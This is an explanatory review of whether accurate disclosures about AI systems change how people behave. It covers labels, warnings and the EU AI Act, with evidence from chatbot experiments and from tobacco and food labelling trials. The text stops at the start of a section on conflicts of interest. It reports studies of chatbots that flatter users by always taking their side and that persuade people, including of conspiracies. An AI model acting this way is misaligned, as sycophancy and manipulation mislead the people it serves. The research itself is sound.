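# Why knowing the truth often fails to protect people from AI systems

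## What people are told about AI systems and how its effect is measured

People who use artificial intelligence (AI) systems receive a growing amount of accurate information about them. Labels identify chatbots as AI, notices under the text box warn of mistakes, developers publish test results, and some systems give reasons for their answers. Disclosure is accurate information about an AI system, given to someone who uses it, is addressed by it or oversees it. Legislators and companies favour disclosure as a safeguard, partly because it costs little and leaves the choice with the user. It works only if knowing the truth about a system changes how people behave.

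Labels that identify a chatbot as AI often do not protect people from being persuaded by it. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 494 British adults talked with a chatbot that argued for a public policy, and a banner told them it was AI. Afterwards, 97.8% of them correctly recalled the label. Their average support for the policy still rose by 13.1 points on a 100-point scale, about the same as the 12.6-point rise among people who saw no label.

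### Kinds of disclosure

The banner in that experiment is an identity disclosure, a statement that a speaker or a piece of content is AI. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, this disclosure is meant to let people make informed decisions about the interaction and adjust their trust accordingly. An intent disclosure also states the goal the operator gave the system and the method it is to use. A chatbot can be accurately labeled as AI while its operator keeps the goal private.

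An uncertainty statement is a word, number or marking that shows how likely a particular answer is to be right, such as "60%" beside a suggested diagnosis. Users can then focus their checking on the doubtful answers. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that such indicators affect how people use AI output, but adds that large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, cannot yet estimate their own uncertainty reliably. A wrong figure does not count as a disclosure here, because a disclosure must be accurate. An error warning is a general notice that the system can make mistakes. It avoids the accuracy problem because it is nearly always true, but it does not help users decide which answers to check.

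A model card is a document in which a developer reports a model's intended uses, test results and limits. A clinic might learn from a skin-cancer model's card that the developer tested the model almost entirely on pale skin, and decide not to use it on other patients. The card protects people when someone is choosing a system, and its likely reader is a buyer or an engineer rather than the person who uses the system.

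Explanations are also given to overseers, the people who approve, reject or correct what an AI system does. They are meant to help overseers spot bad outputs by showing the grounds for them. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example with lay participants, in which an AI model judged whether a used car's asking price was reasonable and added a short reason based on the car's visible condition or its technical specifications. Some systems also display a reasoning trace, the intermediate text a model produces before its answer. It looks like an explanation, but it may not reflect how the model reached the answer.

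### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires two of these safeguards. Article 50, which covers identity disclosure, has applied since 2 August 2026. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 50* page, a provider (the company that puts a system on the market) must design any system that interacts directly with people so that they learn they are dealing with AI by the start of their first interaction. The duty does not apply when this is obvious to a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person, an exception the Commission wants companies to read narrowly.

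Providers must also mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a form that machines can detect. Those whose systems were on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Deployers, the organisations that use a system professionally, must label deepfakes. They must also label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility. They must tell people about any system that reads their emotions or sorts them by biometric data. The article does not require a company to reveal what goal it gave a chatbot.

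The European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out the oversight requirements for high-risk systems, a category that includes AI for recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement. Providers must deliver these systems in a way that enables overseers to understand their limits, interpret and override their output, and stop them. Overseers must also be able "to remain aware" of automation bias, which the article describes as a tendency to rely or over-rely automatically on a system's output. Researchers use the term slightly more broadly, for the tendency to follow an automated aid, or to overlook problems it fails to flag, despite available evidence to the contrary. The article requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", but it sets no test of whether overseers who are aware of the bias catch more errors.

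The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act to move their start to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The delay was partly because technical standards were late. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their designs change significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

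### Five outcomes that studies confuse

Whether a disclosure "works" depends on what a study counts as an effect. Researchers can ask whether people noticed the information, believed it, rated the AI differently, judged the matter at hand differently, or acted differently. A change in one of these is weak evidence of a change in the next.

Studies usually measure whether people noticed a label by asking if they remember seeing it, but people can misremember. In the chatbot experiment, 97.8% of participants who were shown a label remembered seeing one, but so did 29.5% of those who were shown none. People can also believe they are talking to an AI without being told. When asked who they had talked with, 98 to 99% of participants in every group, including the one without a label, answered that it was an AI chatbot.

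Much of the older research measures only how people rate an AI on qualities such as trust, warmth and competence, which is easy to collect. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed the field and concluded that trust ratings do not show whether people use AI advice well. From 729 search results, they kept only 22 studies that measured this with objective metrics. Trust ratings can differ from good use because one person may have to use a system they distrust, while another may trust a system highly since it tends to agree with them.

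Judgements about the matter itself, such as whether a policy is good or a shadow on a scan is a tumour, are closer to what a safeguard is meant to protect. Acting on those judgements is a further step. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used a questionnaire to measure support for policies, which is a judgement, whereas a vote or a donation would be an act. Many laboratory decisions fall between the two. In the study by Mishra and colleagues, participants chose "reasonable" or "overpriced", but they received a fixed payment of £2.50 and did not have to buy the car.

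### Reliance and discrimination

Reliance means acting on an AI system's output. Over-reliance is acting on an output that is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting one that is right. Ibrahim and colleagues stress that over-reliance is a behaviour rather than a feeling. A programmer who accepts code with a security hole is over-relying on the tool, whatever they think of it. Discrimination is the ability to accept right outputs and reject wrong ones, which is different from becoming more or less trusting of all outputs.

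The car experiment shows why the difference matters. Mishra and colleagues selected listings so that the AI was right about exactly 75% of them, and gave 240 people 16 listings each. One group saw only the AI's overall verdict. Another also saw separate verdicts from the photographs and from the specifications, with an explanation for each verdict. (Two further groups received one addition but not the other, and their accuracy fell in between.) Per 100 decisions, the results were these:

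| | Overall verdict only | Separate verdicts and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, person accepted | 50.8 | 58.0 |
| AI right, person rejected (under-reliance) | 24.2 | 17.0 |
| AI wrong, person accepted (over-reliance) | 14.1 | 16.1 |
| AI wrong, person rejected | 10.9 | 8.9 |

With the fuller display, people accepted more of the AI's verdicts, whether right or wrong. They accepted 77.4% of the right verdicts instead of 67.8%, and 64.6% of the wrong ones instead of 56.2%. Because the AI was usually right, accepting more verdicts raised correct decisions from about 62 to 67 in 100. If only accuracy were reported, the fuller display would look like a success. But someone who accepted every verdict without looking at a single car would have been correct 75 times in 100.

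Signal detection theory, a framework from psychology, separates the two things with a pair of numbers. Let H be the share of right outputs that people accept and F the share of wrong outputs that they accept, and let z convert each share into a position on the standard bell curve. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

measures discrimination, and

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

measures the general leaning, with negative values for people who lean towards accepting. A d′ of 0 means no ability to tell right from wrong outputs; someone who accepted 69% of the right ones and 31% of the wrong ones would have a d′ of about 1. The rates in the car experiment work out at a d′ of 0.31 with the overall verdict alone and 0.38 with the fuller display, both poor. The leaning shifted more, from −0.31 to −0.56.

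The effect of such a shift depends on how accurate the AI is. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which models advice-taking in these terms, finds that a readiness to accept helps when the AI is more accurate than the person and can do harm when it is less accurate. If the car participants had kept the same acceptance rates with a weaker model, the fuller display would have led to fewer correct decisions once the AI's accuracy fell below about 47%. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) similarly criticizes how researchers evaluate interfaces, because accuracy and agreement scores do not show whether a design has changed how much evidence people demand before they accept.

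In the table, "accepted" means only that a participant agreed with the verdict. Participants saw the verdict and the listing together, and some would have reached the same answer alone. Most of the studies in the review by Raees and Papangelis instead compare people's answers before and after the advice.

### Randomisation, effect sizes and the meaning of "no effect"

Both experiments used randomised assignment, in which chance decides who receives which information. With enough participants, the groups resemble each other on average in age, politics, scepticism and all other traits, including unmeasured ones. If the groups then differ afterwards by more than chance would readily produce, the information is the likely cause. The measured effect is an average, so a label that made half its readers warier and the other half more trusting by the same amount would appear to have no effect.

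To compare results across different scales, researchers often report the effect size d, which is unrelated to d′. It is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.15 puts the average member of one group at about the 56th percentile of the other. A larger d does not always mean a more important effect, because d also depends on the spread. In the car experiment, a gain of 5.1 percentage points in accuracy amounted to a d of 0.42 because participants' scores were close together, while 3.7 points on the chatbot experiment's 100-point attitude scale amounted to only 0.15.

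Every such figure is an estimate. A confidence interval gives the range of effects that are reasonably compatible with the data. If researchers repeated a study many times, about 95% of their 95% intervals would contain the true value. After allowing for differences between policy issues in their statistical model, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimated the label's effect on persuasion at 0.06 points, with a 90% interval from −1.97 to 2.08.

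By convention, a result is statistically significant if a difference at least that large would occur less than 5% of the time when there is no real effect. Reports routinely and mistakenly describe results that miss this threshold as showing "no effect". Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) explain in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* that a study can miss it because there is no effect, or because the sample was too small or too variable to reveal one. In the car experiment, separate verdicts raised accuracy by an average of 2.2 percentage points, which was not significant, but the experiment had at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it was about 3.7 points or larger. The result is compatible with either no benefit or a modest one, and Mishra and colleagues do not treat it as evidence that there is no benefit.

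To show that an effect is negligible, researchers need an equivalence test. They first choose the smallest effect that would matter to them, preferably before they see the data, as *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) recommends. They then run one test against the hypothesis that the true effect is larger than this in the positive direction, and another against the hypothesis that it is larger in the negative direction. If the data reject both hypotheses at the 5% level, any effect is probably too small to matter. Researchers can reach the same decision by checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the chosen bounds.

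Rauchfleisch and Jungherr set their bounds at 3.7 points in either direction, and their interval falls well inside. They can therefore claim that the label made practically no difference to persuasion, which is stronger than saying they found no difference. The strength of that claim depends on the bounds. A reduction of 3.7 points would be 29% of the 12.6-point shift that the chatbot produced without a label, and some regulators might think a reduction that large well worth having. The interval is more useful to them than the test result, since its lower end puts the largest plausible reduction at about 2 points, roughly a sixth of the chatbot's influence.

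## Theories of why a true belief can leave behaviour unchanged

Psychologists, safety researchers and philosophers have offered several explanations for why people can notice an accurate label, as they did in the chatbot experiment, and still respond no differently. Which explanation is right matters to regulators because it affects which remedies will work. Larger type, for example, may help people who overlook a notice, but it won't help people who already know the fact.

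### The recipient already knew

The simplest explanation is that people learned nothing new from the label. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr offer this as one possible reason for their result, since almost everyone in the unlabeled group also knew they were talking to an AI. Suppose that 2% of people would have taken the chatbot for a human, and that the label stopped it from persuading them at all. The average shift of 12.6 points would then fall by only 0.25 points, far too little for the experiment to detect. The experiment therefore provides almost no evidence about people whom an unlabeled chatbot would have fooled.

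If this explanation is right, labels should matter where people would otherwise guess wrong, perhaps in a feed of short posts by strangers. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) came close to testing this by comparing a chatbot that identified itself as AI with one that falsely identified itself as human. The difference in persuasion was 0.00 scale points immediately and 0.018 points five weeks later, with standard errors (the typical size of the sampling error) of 0.033 and 0.038. If participants believed the false claim, prior knowledge could not explain the similar results, because the two groups had different beliefs about whether they were talking to an AI.

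### A break between the warning and the action

Safety researchers usually treat a warning as the first step in a sequence. Conzola and Wogalter (2001), who reviewed research on workplace warnings, use a version called the communication–human information processing model. A source sends a message through a channel, such as a printed label. The person must then pay attention to it, understand it, believe it, feel motivated to comply and act. Failure at any stage stops the process, and the losses add up. If 80% of the people who reach each of these five stages get through it, only about a third (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33) get through them all.

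If the model is right, repairing the broken link will change behaviour and strengthening any other link will not. Research on physical hazards suggests where AI warnings might break down. *Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation* (Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson, 2002) recommends that a warning include a signal word, a description of the hazard, its consequences and instructions for avoiding it. A good chemical label, for example, mentions severe lung injury and names the protective equipment to wear. A notice that "AI can make mistakes" describes a hazard but omits the consequences and what to do about them.

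Wogalter and colleagues also report that warnings work best close to the hazard in time and space. In one study they cite, 98% of participants noticed a warning on the filing cabinet they were using. An error warning under a chatbot's text box is equally close to every answer, right or wrong.

The chain is a useful checklist but a weak theory, because after any failure someone can name a link that might have broken. Researchers can learn from it only if they measure each link separately. The chain also assumes that beliefs and attitudes lead to action, which is doubtful for AI persuasion. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that AI persuasion increased the share of people who signed a real petition by more than 10 percentage points, but found no evidence that its effects on attitudes and behaviour were correlated. A disclosure could therefore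 weaken a chatbot's effect on opinions without changing the number of signatures.

### Recognising a tactic

In *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, Friestad and Wright (1994) propose that consumers learn over time what sellers want, which tactics they use and how to deal with them. A customer may enjoy a shop assistant's compliments until she notices that they always come just before the price. She then hears them as a sales technique and discounts them. Resistance is only one use of this knowledge. In the model, consumers also use selling attempts to refine their opinions of the product and the seller, and those opinions could improve.

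The model implies that disclosure should reduce persuasion if it tells people what the speaker is trying to do and how, unless the aim was already obvious. Such disclosure should also change what people think of whoever is behind the message. Disclosing only who or what is speaking should have little effect. The intent disclosure that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested alongside the plain label fits the model well, since it roughly halved the chatbot's influence.

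A warning about sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with and flatter its user, fits less well. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, asked 2,610 people to discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. A banner warning that the chatbot might validate them even when they were wrong lowered their trust in it. The banner did not reliably change how right they thought they were, or how willing they were to make amends. The study cannot rule out a meaningful effect, because the confidence interval for feeling in the right included reductions of up to 0.19 standard deviations, and the researchers had set 0.15 as the smallest effect of interest.

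Still, this warning described the tactic plainly, and people seem to have believed it. The persuasion knowledge model may be compatible with this result, because the warning didn't mention a persuader with something to gain. An experiment could keep the flattery constant and vary only whether people learn that a company profits from it. If resistance depends on recognising a motive, people who learn about the profit should resist the flattery more.

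### Responses that persist beside a belief

Some psychologists think a person can hold two attitudes to the same thing. The explicit attitude is the one they would state, and the implicit attitude is an automatic reaction. When they change their mind, the new explicit attitude may override the old reaction without erasing it. The old reaction then returns when they lack the time or attention to recall the new attitude.

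Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta applied this idea to flattery. In one study described by HKUST, the Hong Kong university behind the research, 55 students received a leaflet in which a fictional department store blatantly flattered them. The researchers measured the students' instant and more considered responses, then asked about the store again three days later. Across the research, people discounted flattery they knew to be insincere, but HKUST (2010) reports that a positive effect could remain. According to the American Marketing Association's *Even Phony Flattery Helps Close Deals*, the implicit attitude had more influence on what followed than the explicit one.

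A disclosure might fail to change people's automatic reactions because it consists of words. *Of Two Minds*, a 2006 psychology paper, found that explicit attitudes to a person changed with verbal information about that person's behaviour, while implicit attitudes changed with positive or negative primes flashed too briefly for participants to notice. If AI disclosures work the same way, they will change questionnaire answers more than unreflective behaviour. The gap should narrow when people have a reason and a chance to think, the two conditions that *The MODE model* (Fazio and Olson, 2013) uses to explain when behaviour is deliberate rather than spontaneous. Researchers could test this by giving everyone the same disclosure and making half of them decide at once. If the disclosure leaves behaviour unchanged only because people already knew the fact, the time limit should not alter its effect.

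In *Alief and Belief* (2008), the philosopher Tamar Szabó Gendler proposes a mental state separate from belief. She calls it "alief", an automatic bundle of a perception, a feeling and an impulse to act. One of her examples is the Grand Canyon Skywalk, a glass walkway that extends 70 feet beyond the canyon's rim. Visitors who step onto it must believe that it will hold them, yet some cling to the side. Gendler argues that they believe they are safe but "alieve" that they are about to fall. She rejects pretence, self-deception, doubt about the glass and a lapse of memory as explanations.

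Her example of a watch set five minutes fast is closer to an AI disclosure. The owner set the watch and knows exactly how wrong it is, but still hurries on seeing the time. A reminder would not help, because the owner already knows the time is wrong, but resetting the watch would work immediately. This suggests changing a chatbot's manner rather than rewording its disclosure. The sycophancy experiment gives the idea some indirect support. The warnings did not reduce people's feelings of being understood, validated and cared for, and Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may work through those feelings, though they did not test this.

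Other philosophers doubt that alief exists. Kwong (2012) argues in *Resisting Aliefs* that ordinary beliefs and desires can explain many of the cases. Someone on the Skywalk might hold the rail just because they dislike feeling dizzy. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel (2008) describes people whose reactions contradict what they sincerely say as "in-between" believing and not believing it. On that view, a user who agrees that a chatbot is a machine but confides in it as a friend does not fully believe the disclosure. A questionnaire that records only agreement would then overstate how many people the disclosure had convinced.

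### Treating computers as people

Nass and Moon (2000) explain more specifically what triggers such reactions. In *Machines and Mindlessness*, they argue that people apply social rules to computers "mindlessly", an idea they take from the psychologist Ellen Langer. Social cues such as conversation or praise set off a practised routine, which people follow without considering what they are dealing with. Nass and Moon reject the alternative explanation that people believe computers are human. If they are right, a label that says "this is AI" would tell people only what they already know.

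The best-known experiment, published in 1994, tested whether people are polite to computers. A desktop computer taught Stanford students some facts, tested them and praised its own teaching. Students who rated the computer's performance on the same machine gave it 5.6 on average, while those who used an identical machine in another room gave it 4.5, a difference that looked like politeness. Each group had only ten students. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) repeated the experiment with 132 people and found an average of 5.7 in both groups.

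Heyselaar suggests that people treat machines socially only while the technology is new. However, the participants may also have assumed that the two computers shared data and been polite to both. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* argues that chatbots are still new enough for the theory to apply and give stronger social cues than a desktop computer. Both accounts face the difficulty that the original research used simple machines in single sessions, as *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) points out, whereas a current chatbot can adapt to its user over months.

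Labels do change some social behaviour. Aharoni and Fridlund (2007) found that people showed more interpersonal behaviour towards an interviewer identified as human than towards one identified as a computer. *One size fits all?* likewise found that people acted less considerately towards robots than towards humans. The claim that people treat computers exactly like people is therefore too strong. A weaker version still predicts that removing praise and small talk from a chatbot will reduce its influence more than labelling it will. If Heyselaar is right, the social part of that influence should also fade as chatbots become ordinary, with or without labels.

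### Influence that seems to affect only others

People may accept that an AI system misleads its users but not think that they are being misled themselves. W. Phillips Davison's *The Third-Person Effect in Communication* (1983) describes a general pattern in which most people suppose that a persuasive message affects others more than it affects them. Monck's *The Third Person Effect* quotes Davison's account of two American surveys from 1945. Nearly four in five respondents said that the mass killing of Jews in Europe had not changed their attitudes to Jews in the United States, but in one of the surveys over half expected other people's attitudes to change.

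In later surveys in two Midwestern cities, almost 90% of people judged themselves less influenced by mass media than others were (*Discrepancy between Perceived First-Person and Perceived Third-Person Mass Media Effects*, 1991). They cannot all have been less influenced than the typical person. Surveys like these do not measure actual influence, so people may be exaggerating the effect on others or, as Davison wondered, underestimating the effect on themselves. Only the second error would help explain why they ignore a warning.

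If users underestimate their own susceptibility, a general warning should raise their estimate of the danger to other users without changing their own behaviour. Personal evidence should work better, such as a record of the wrong answers the user accepted last month. Ibrahim and colleagues list the third-person effect among the possible reasons their warnings failed. They make a similar comparison with preventive health, where people act on a risk only when they feel personally susceptible.

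### Having no better option

A person can believe a disclosure, apply it to themselves and still have no better option. Suppose a woman uses a chatbot to translate her father's hospital discharge letter. She knows from a disclosure that it sometimes mistranslates, but she cannot read the original and has no interpreter to call. She cannot tell from the disclosure which sentences, if any, are wrong, so she follows the translation. A researcher looking only at her behaviour could not distinguish her from someone who never read the disclosure.

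This explanation requires no error on her part. If it is right, the same disclosure will start to work when people get a usable alternative, such as an interpreter on the phone. If the third-person effect is the reason instead, many people still would not call, because they see the risk as someone else's. Wogalter and colleagues advise that a warning should describe specific actions people can take to avoid the hazard, which assumes that such actions exist.

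### When ignoring a disclosure is rational

Unchanged behaviour need not mean that a reader is unprotected, although most of these accounts treat it as a failure that needs explaining. Whether an argument is sound does not depend on who wrote it, so a reader who has checked each step has no reason to discount the conclusion on learning that an AI produced it. Careful readers would show the same near-zero difference between the "human" and AI chatbots as careless ones. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite work by Boissin and colleagues in which talking with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories even when people thought it was human, so indifference to the speaker did those people no harm.

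It can also do harm. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports the finding stated in its title, so an argument's success in persuading someone is not evidence that it is sound. The defence works only for readers who can tell good arguments from bad ones, and studies that compare average persuasion with and without a label do not measure this ability.

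Even true evidence can mislead if the speaker selects it. Suppose a policy has five favourable studies and five unfavourable ones, and a chatbot describes three of the favourable ones. A source that picked three studies at random would pick only favourable ones one time in twelve (5/10 × 4/9 × 3/8), so a reader who assumes the source is impartial has some reason to think that the research favours the policy. A campaign's chatbot built to pick favourable studies would do so every time. A rational reader should therefore discount the evidence after learning the chatbot's aim, but not after learning only that it is an AI.

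The persuasion knowledge model predicts the same pattern, so finding that an intent disclosure works does not show which account is right. Researchers could distinguish them by pairing the disclosure with either strong or weak arguments. Rational readers would mostly discount the weak ones, while people who resist persuasion in general would discount both.

The same objection applies to advice that people cannot check. Imagine a user who answers 100 questions with help from an AI that is right on 80% of them. Working alone, the user is right on 60% of every kind of question, including those the AI gets wrong. All mistakes are equally bad, and answering alone takes no extra effort. When the user rejects an AI answer, they start afresh and may arrive at the same answer.

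| What the user does | Right answers accepted from the AI | Right answers found alone | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100 × 0.8 = 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Rejects a random fifth after a true general warning | 80 × 0.8 = 64 | 20 × 0.6 = 12 | 76 |
| Rejects only what a cue flags (half the errors, no right answers) | 80 | 10 × 0.6 = 6 | 86 |

The user who ignores the true warning does better than the one who heeds it. Heeding it reduces the number of wrong AI answers accepted from 20 to 16, but adds eight mistakes of the user's own. A study that measured only over-reliance would miss those eight mistakes, and the warning would look like a success. Heeding the warning would help only if the AI's mistakes were more than twice as harmful as the user's, or if the user were more accurate than the AI to begin with. The cue helps because it makes the user better at telling right answers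 from wrong ones, whereas the warning only makes the user more reluctant to accept answers.

A real cue would also flag some right answers. Let a be the AI's accuracy and u the user's, and let the cue flag a share w of the AI's wrong answers and a share r of its right ones. If the user replaces flagged answers with their own, they gain (1 − a)wu by correcting errors and lose ar(1 − u) by replacing right answers with wrong ones. With a = 0.8 and u = 0.6, the gain is 0.12w and the loss is 0.32r, so the cue helps only if it flags wrong answers at more than about 2.7 times the rate of right ones. A cue that flags half the wrong answers, for example, helps only if it flags fewer than about 19% of the right ones.

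The assumption most likely to fail is that the user does equally well on every kind of question, since questions that are hard for an AI may be hard for people too. If the user were right on only 30% of the questions that the AI gets wrong, but still on 60% overall, random rejections would again give 76% accuracy, while the cue would give 83% instead of 86%. A user who knew that this cue never flags a right answer could rule out each flagged answer before trying again, and might do better than the table shows.

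## Trials of warning labels, disclosed conflicts of interest and openly given placebos

Printed warnings and mandatory disclosures long predate chatbots, and researchers have tested them on smokers, shoppers, patients and people taking advice. Many of these trials measured behaviour, which studies of AI labels rarely do. Some results contradict the idea that a message must change a belief before it can change behaviour, and in one line of research, disclosure left people worse off.

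### Warning labels on products

The features that make people notice a warning mostly differ from those that make them follow it. *Warnings and Disclosures* (Andrews, 2011), a chapter of a US Food and Drug Administration guide, summarises a 2004 meta-analysis by Argo and Main that pooled the results of more than 44 studies. People paid more attention to warnings that were vivid, appeared on the product itself or came with an unfamiliar product. None of the features examined affected how well people understood a warning. Whether people complied depended on how well they knew the product and how burdensome it was to comply.

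Purmehdi and colleagues (2017), in *The effectiveness of warning labels for consumers*, pooled 243 effects from 66 articles. They separated labels that tell people to stop or cut down from labels that tell them how to use a product safely. The effects are correlations, where 0 means the label made no difference.

| Outcome | "Stop or cut down" labels | "Use it safely" labels |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.32 | 0.35 |
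| Comprehension | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Recall | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Judgement | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Behaviour | 0.18 | 0.39 |

If half the people in a study see a label and half of all participants behave as it advises, a correlation of 0.18 means that 59% of those who saw the label behaved that way, compared with 41% of those who didn't see it. A correlation of 0.39 means 69.5% compared with 30.5%.

Labels meant to make people stop using a product affect behaviour less than attention, as the chain model of warnings predicts. Safe-use labels affect behaviour nearly twice as much as judgement, which the model does not predict. The averages for each stage may come from different studies, so they don't follow one group of people through the chain. Still, the contrast is large, and a plausible explanation is that people can follow a safe-use label without giving up the product. Someone can wear gloves because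 of the label on a drain cleaner, without changing their opinion of it, and still unblock the drain, whereas a smoker who follows the advice on the pack has to give up smoking.

These averages include many failures. *Evidence on the Effects of Mandatory Disclaimers in Advertising* (Green and Armstrong, 2012) argues that such disclaimers do not benefit consumers. It cites a 1997 meta-analysis in which warnings raised compliance by 15.7% on average but had no effect, or made things worse, in a third of comparisons. Andrews cites the same analysis as evidence that warnings work. Both readings are fair, so a regulator cannot assume that a new warning will work just because warnings usually do.

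### Pictures on cigarette packs

Few experiments on cigarette warnings have measured smoking itself. Brewer, Hall and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Pictorial Cigarette Pack Warnings on Changes in Smoking Behavior*, recruited 2,149 adult smokers in California and North Carolina. Once a week for four weeks, participants brought in their cigarettes and research staff stuck labels on the packs. One group got a standard US text warning on the side of the pack. The other group's warning included a picture of the harm and covered the top half of the front and back.

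In the picture group, 40% of smokers reported trying to quit for at least a day, compared with 34% in the text group. By the end of the trial, 5.7% of the picture group and 3.8% of the text group said they had not smoked for a week.

The pictures did not change beliefs about the danger of smoking. Both groups rated their own likelihood of harm from smoking at 3.4 on a five-point scale (95% confidence interval for the difference, −0.05 to 0.10). The pictures did cause more fear and disgust, and they led people to think more about the warning and talk more about quitting. According to a follow-up analysis described in UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health's *Picture warnings on cigarette packs change behavior*, the pictures worked because they were upsetting and memorable.

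Unlike people in the chatbot experiment, who knew the fact and responded no differently, people here changed their behaviour in response to a fact they already knew, apparently because something made them feel it. This fits Gendler's account, in which automatic reactions can drive behaviour separately from belief, better than it fits the idea that people act after revising their estimate of a risk.

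The trial relied on smokers' own reports of their quit attempts, and some smokers may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. The picture labels were also larger and more prominent than the text labels, which may explain part of the effect.

In *Effect of Graphic Warning Labels on Cigarette Packs on US Smokers' Cognitions*, Strong, Pierce and colleagues (2021) studied 357 daily smokers in San Diego who were not ready to quit. For three months, one group could buy cigarettes from the study's website in ordinary US packs, another in blank packs and a third in packs with Australian warning pictures, one of which showed a gangrenous foot. Thoughts of quitting rose by about half a standard deviation more with the pictures than with ordinary packs. But the picture group cut down by 2.2 cigarettes a day, hardly more than the 2.0 in the ordinary-pack group. Saliva tests for cotinine, which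 the body makes from nicotine, showed no clear difference either.

The two trials conflict less than they seem to. Only 16 people in the San Diego trial had gone 30 days without smoking. The pictures multiplied the odds of quitting by an estimated 1.1, with an interval from 0.32 to 3.79, which easily includes the 1.53 that Brewer and colleagues found for a week without cigarettes. Participants also got about half their cigarettes from other sources, which weakened the treatment.

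The San Diego result is a bigger problem for research that measures only intentions, because participants thought more about quitting but the study found no reduction in smoking. UNC Lineberger's *E-cigarette warnings lower vaping interest and raise quit intentions* describes a meta-analysis with 22,549 participants. Its main results also concern intentions, which may not translate into less vaping.

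### Warnings that people see repeatedly

Habituation is the decline in attention to a message that people see repeatedly. Brewer and colleagues estimate that someone who smokes a pack a day could see a pack warning about 600 times a month, and their trial lasted only four weeks. A study by Borland and colleagues, included in the systematic review *The effectiveness of graphic health warnings on tobacco products*, followed smokers in four countries and found that text and picture warnings both lost some of their effect over time, although the effects lasted better in Canada than in Britain. According to Andrews, people become especially insensitive to warnings that prove to be false alarms, exaggerate, or are not followed by immediate harm.

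Computer security researchers have observed the process more directly. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance and colleagues (2018) tracked people's eye movements and brain activity as they viewed repeated warnings over a working week. Attention fell with repetition and recovered only partly between days. In a separate three-week field experiment, participants installing phone apps grew less and less likely to heed warnings about the permissions the apps requested. The decline was much smaller when the warnings' appearance kept changing.

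People do not ignore every security warning. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed more than 25 million warnings in the Chrome and Firefox browsers. Users clicked past fewer than a quarter of the warnings about malicious software and fraudulent sites, but past about 70% of Chrome's warnings about faulty security certificates. Certificate warnings often appear on harmless sites, so Andrews's point about false alarms may explain part of the gap. Users could also comply easily by leaving the page.

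### Food labels that change the recipe

A food label can improve the diet of someone who never reads it by leading the manufacturer to change the product. *A Meta-Analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors* (Shangguan et al., 2019) pooled 60 studies from 11 countries and estimated the effects on consumers' diets and on manufacturers' products separately.

Labels reduced consumers' energy intake by 6.6% and fat intake by 10.6%, and raised their vegetable consumption by 13.5%. World Obesity's *A Meta Analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors* reports no significant change in how much sodium, saturated fat, fruit or whole grain people ate. But manufacturers cut the sodium in their products by 8.9% and artificial trans fat by 64.3%. For sodium, then, there is stronger evidence that labels changed products than that they changed diets.

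The manufacturer figures are much less certain than the consumer ones. The trans fat estimate combines only three results, with an interval from 37.5% to 91.1%. The sodium estimate combines four, and its interval barely excludes zero. Companies may also have had other reasons to remove trans fat, such as bad publicity. The evidence is also geographically narrow, since more than half of the 39 articles in a later review, *Front-of-Package Nutrition Labeling and Its Impact on Food Industry Practices*, concern Australia and New Zealand.

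The wording and design of a label affect what shoppers choose. *Impact of color-coded and warning nutrition labelling schemes* (Song et al., 2021) compared several designs across 134 studies. Warnings about particular nutrients multiplied the odds of choosing a healthier product by 3.61, while traffic-light colours multiplied them by 1.5. If half of shoppers would choose the healthier product without a label, these figures imply that 78% would choose it with a nutrient warning and 60% with traffic-light colours.

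Nobody knows how long these effects on shoppers last. *The estimated impact of mandatory front-of-pack nutrition labelling policies*, which models the effect of such labels on obesity in England, assumes that they stay constant, having found no evidence either way. The effect of a new recipe does not depend on shoppers' attention, so it cannot fade as they get used to the labels.

### Disclosed conflicts of interest

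An adviser has a conflict of interest when the duty to give good advice clashes with personal gain. If the adviser discloses the conflict, the recipient can in principle discount the advice by the right amount. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested this with jars of coins, and Cain's dissertation of the same title gives the full method and results.

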